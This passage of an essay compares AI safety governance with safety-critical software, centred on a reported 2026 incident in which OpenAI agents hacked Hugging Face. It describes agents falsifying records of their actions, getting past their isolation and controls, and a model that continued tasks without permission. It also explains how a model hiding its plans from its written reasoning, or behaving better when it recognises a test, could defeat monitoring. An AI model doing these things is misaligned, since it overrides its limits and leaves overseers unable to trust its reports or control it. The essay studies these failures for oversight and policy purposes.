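| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. AECL had failed in a similar way when a physicist asked whether the Therac-25 could deliver its beam without spreading it. In both cases, someone had noticed a warning sign, but the people who could have stopped the system did not connect it to a problem.

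Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it was quick by historical standards. Two long reports came out 44 days after the break-in ended, whereas the standard account of the Therac-25 appeared six years after the last overdose. In another case, agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June, but the US government didn't hear about it until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. A delay like that matters more than the quality of any eventual report, because the people who run a system cannot check for damage from an incident they don't know about.

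### Investigators on the premises

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to write the second report. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and they talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Leveson and Turner had no such access when they studied the Therac-25. METR and Redwood took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models to help with the analysis.

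The investigators' independence was limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI restricted the outside analysis to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from the last week. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

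METR wants a fuller inquiry than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that inquiry would include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects it to take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", which is a fair standard. When the NTSB investigated the 737 MAX, Boeing could not rule out questions about its own assumptions, which turned out to be what mattered.

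In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they were doing, a problem aircraft investigators rarely face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these falsifications were all small trials. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

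The result is a good account of what the agents did during one week, but it explains much less about why they did it and doesn't address whether the repairs will work. It also covers only one incident. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may dispute what counts as an incident. If the number is anywhere near right, the field has many cases but lacks a way for outsiders to study them.

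### Looking for hazards, and putting up barriers

After the breach, OpenAI learned some things that a hazard analysis is meant to find beforehand. The cyber test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The company found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents had discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents with no way to succeed and no acceptable way to give up had kept trying more extreme things. An analyst applying Leveson's prompts to the test would probably have asked what an agent does when its task is impossible. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the analyst would still have had to guess how far the agents would go.

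Independent protection carries over better. A hardware interlock on a radiotherapy machine doesn't depend on how the software works, and a computer with no internet connection contains an agent in the same way, whatever the agent is trying to do. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now believes the most advanced training should have no live internet access. It combines this isolation with monitoring and other layers so that one failure does not lead directly to harm.

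The company has also built a stop control that works outside the individual research programs. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same announcement, says the control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The July break-in lasted for days, so this would have been fast enough if anyone had given the command.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and a model that writes "I will cheat here" is much easier to catch than one that leaves this out. In July the agents tampered with records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so it would have given a monitor plenty of evidence. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. A later model that learned to keep its plans out of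 its written reasoning would weaken the monitoring, and the same model might also be the best at getting through the isolation. Multiplying the two layers' probabilities of failure would then understate the chance that both fail, as it did for separately written programs.

The isolation failed again on 20 September, after two months of repairs, when a research model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

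### Danger levels that the developer sets

Developers also grade their precautions by possible harm, as DO-178 does with its software levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

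| | Software level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the grade | The worst effect of a failure on a particular aircraft | What the model is able to do, wherever people use it |
| When engineers know the grade | Before they write the program | After testing a model that is at least partly trained |
| What a higher grade demands | More evidence that the program is correct | Stronger safeguards around the model |
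| Who wrote the rules | A joint committee of companies and authorities | The developer |
| Who decides whether a product has met them | The authority, with help from company representatives | The developer |

Aircraft engineers know the software level early enough to plan the checking, but a developer that needs special safeguards while it trains a Critical model has to predict that the model will be Critical. In August, OpenAI erred on the side of caution and decided that its Astra models might be Critical in cybersecurity. It applied its strictest security rules to all work on them and left a significant number of jobs paused until it could move them to safer systems. This is good evidence that a threshold can make a company delay its own work.

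A capability grade can also miss the hazard. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy" as research categories, meaning OpenAI was studying them but had not set thresholds. The July agents were skilled attackers, and the framework tracked that ability, but they also worked for days and got around their controls. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so rules that apply before release would not have covered it.

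Companies can change these frameworks when they like. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own in August. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks named in California's AI law and the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI expects to update it too.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It instead promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, a public plan for improving safety, and a veto for senior officers and the board over big advances in capability. It says it will work towards outside review of the reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as "a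 plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change the contents at any time. He also notes that the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do.

Young fields need to revise their rules, sometimes often. The first three versions of DO-178 came out within ten years. But nobody could rewrite DO-178 on their own to get an airliner released, and the committee that produced DO-178C had instructions not to make certification easier or harder. An AI company whose own threshold would block a release can change it without persuading such a committee.

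Several proposals would replace individual companies' safety standards with common ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, proposes that government agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels, modelled on nuclear facility categories and laboratory biosafety levels. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that every company should have to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability.

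Their proposal needs a way to measure capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

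### Arguing that training is safe

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the written safety arguments that British defence suppliers have to produce. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

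The guidelines respond quite directly to the summer's problems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that developers should keep records that agents cannot alter, test their isolation with models from the current training run, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models can tell when they are being tested. The guidelines did not cover use inside the company or by customers, but by November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage.

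A small and entirely hypothetical piece of such a case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in this training run can reach the internet |
| Argument | The computers have no connection to the outside, so it does not matter what the agent tries |
| Evidence | Network plans, an inspection, and a week in which the company's best existing models tried to get out and failed |

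An assessor could reasonably question the last item, because it shows only that existing models could not get out, and the purpose of the training run is to produce a better one. Ariane 4's navigation software raised a similar problem when it was reused on Ariane 5, since the good evidence for it came from the earlier rocket. Testing with models from the run itself, as OpenAI recommends, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model goes on improving after each test. The missing connection is therefore the strongest part of the argument, and the model's performance is the weakest.

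It is much harder to support the claim that an agent would not try to escape even if it could. Nobody can check a model's weights for that intention, so the evidence has to come from watching how the model behaves.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the foundations of existing safety cases for advanced AI and recommends learning from the methods of older safety-critical industries. One such lesson, from the Nimrod, could be that the value of a safety case depends on the people who review it. OpenAI's decisions may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither body is equivalent to an outside assessor who can refuse to sign a safety case.

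### Four assessors and no Slack

In September, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
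| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
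| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI has given up some control. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

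Critics say this access falls far short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects the access to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

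None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main job of the FAA's representatives at aircraft manufacturers. The assessors have less to fear from OpenAI than the representatives do from the manufacturer, but they see less and leave sooner. Both arrangements are worth having. The larger difference is that the FAA's representatives work for an authority that can refuse a certificate, while OpenAI's assessors can only publish their findings.

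Governments have begun to ask more of AI developers. An Illinois law will require audits of developers from 2028. California passed a transparency law in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how the state implements it to have effects well outside California. The White House has asked companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, as Semafor's *View* describes, but it does not plan to publish details of the method. Keeping the criteria secret might protect national security, but it also prevents anyone from discovering that different evaluators are reaching different verdicts, as reviewers eventually discovered with DO-178B.

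### What does not carry over

Everything DO-178 asks for depends on written requirements, and nobody can write complete ones for a general-purpose model. Parnas's tables for the Darlington reactor gave a correct output for every possible input, but no such table exists for a requirement like "stay within what the user has authorised". Developers find out what the requirement should have covered by watching models break it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a long-running model had failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access, which is the fly-fix-fly approach that the Air Force stopped relying on for missiles.

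New tests catch some problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because in testing it was less honest than the previous model about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. But a passed test is weaker evidence for a model than for a reactor's shutdown system, which cannot tell a simulated emergency from a real one. The formula for failure-free running assumes that each trial is a fair sample of real use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, the results show only how it behaves in tests, however many the developer runs.

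Deliberate misuse also undermines the same formula. Aircraft software encounters rare conditions by chance, so a fault triggered by one input in a billion is nearly harmless. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will search for that input and can share it with others. The model is also most dangerous in that person's hands when it works well, so making it more reliable doesn't reduce the danger. The history of safety-critical software offers little precedent for this problem. One exception is Windows 2000, which evaluators certified while attackers were looking for flaws in other parts of the program.

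A model in training has a safe state because its developer can stop the run, as OpenAI did for 11 days. Once a model is in use, the safe state is less obvious. Switching it off may interrupt work that hospitals or power companies depend on, and it does not undo anything an agent has already done on someone else's computer. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people hold copies that the developer cannot switch off. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

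The best models are also replaced much faster than aircraft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time a model spent at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks. Rushby put the gap between aircraft generations at 10 to 20 years. At Epoch's rate, the best model would change about 75 times in 10 years. The comparison is partly unfair, because a new leader may be a modest revision of an old one, more like a software update than a new aircraft. But checking it takes just as long. Apollo's assessment will last four months, and METR's full inquiry into one incident could continue after the model involved has lost its lead.

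### Does the software precedent apply?

On a hopeful reading, software's history shows that a field can build sound judgment before it has had many disasters. Feakins and colleagues support an important part of this reading when they say that AI developers can learn from established methods of assurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, shares the assumption behind this reading, though he does not argue from the history of software. He says the risk from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

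The events of 2026 give this view some support. A break-in that apparently injured nobody led to two detailed public reports, better isolation and a first attempt at safety cases, all within five months. GPT-6.1 Astra was withdrawn on judgment, before any customers were harmed. But OpenAI had six weeks of warnings before the July breach, and the isolation it rebuilt afterward failed in September. The precedent is also less encouraging than it sounds. Software engineers did learn from a few accidents, but six of those were the Therac-25 overdoses, and the good record of airliners since then is partly due to pilots who recovered from faults nobody had found.

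The hopeful reading also depends on early failures being small and visible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The Semafor columnist, who is less worried, compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades to become safe. But he grants that if people could lose control of powerful enough models, AI would be "the first technology in history where we can't afford to learn that way". Altman and Brockman partly share that worry, arguing that even a model with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities went far enough beyond what people can understand.

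The opposing view is that software succeeded where designs were simple, stable and backed up, so we can learn little about these models from its history. This view draws heavily on Leveson and Rushby, who were writing about conventional software. Leveson thought Darlington's program was simple enough to analyse thoroughly and Sizewell's was too complex, and Rushby attributed aviation's record partly to slow change. OpenAI concedes much of this in its remark about complexity that emerges at each new level.

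Simplicity is the weakest part of that case. The British authorities licensed Sizewell anyway, and airliners fly safely on programs much larger than either reactor's. At Sizewell, the authorities had a definite task, a modest claim about reliability and a hard-wired backup. The sceptics have the stronger argument on the other two points. Boeing changed MCAS late and left it without a second sensor, and it led to two crashes in an industry with far more experience than AI developers have.

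Whether those conditions are missing depends partly on who is using the model. If a hospital uses a model to draft letters for a doctor to sign, the model has a definite task and the doctor serves as a backup. The hospital can work out the worst effect of a bad letter and decide how much checking the letters need, much as an aircraft company would. The developer cannot do that work for everyone who buys the model, and may well have replaced the model before the hospital finishes.
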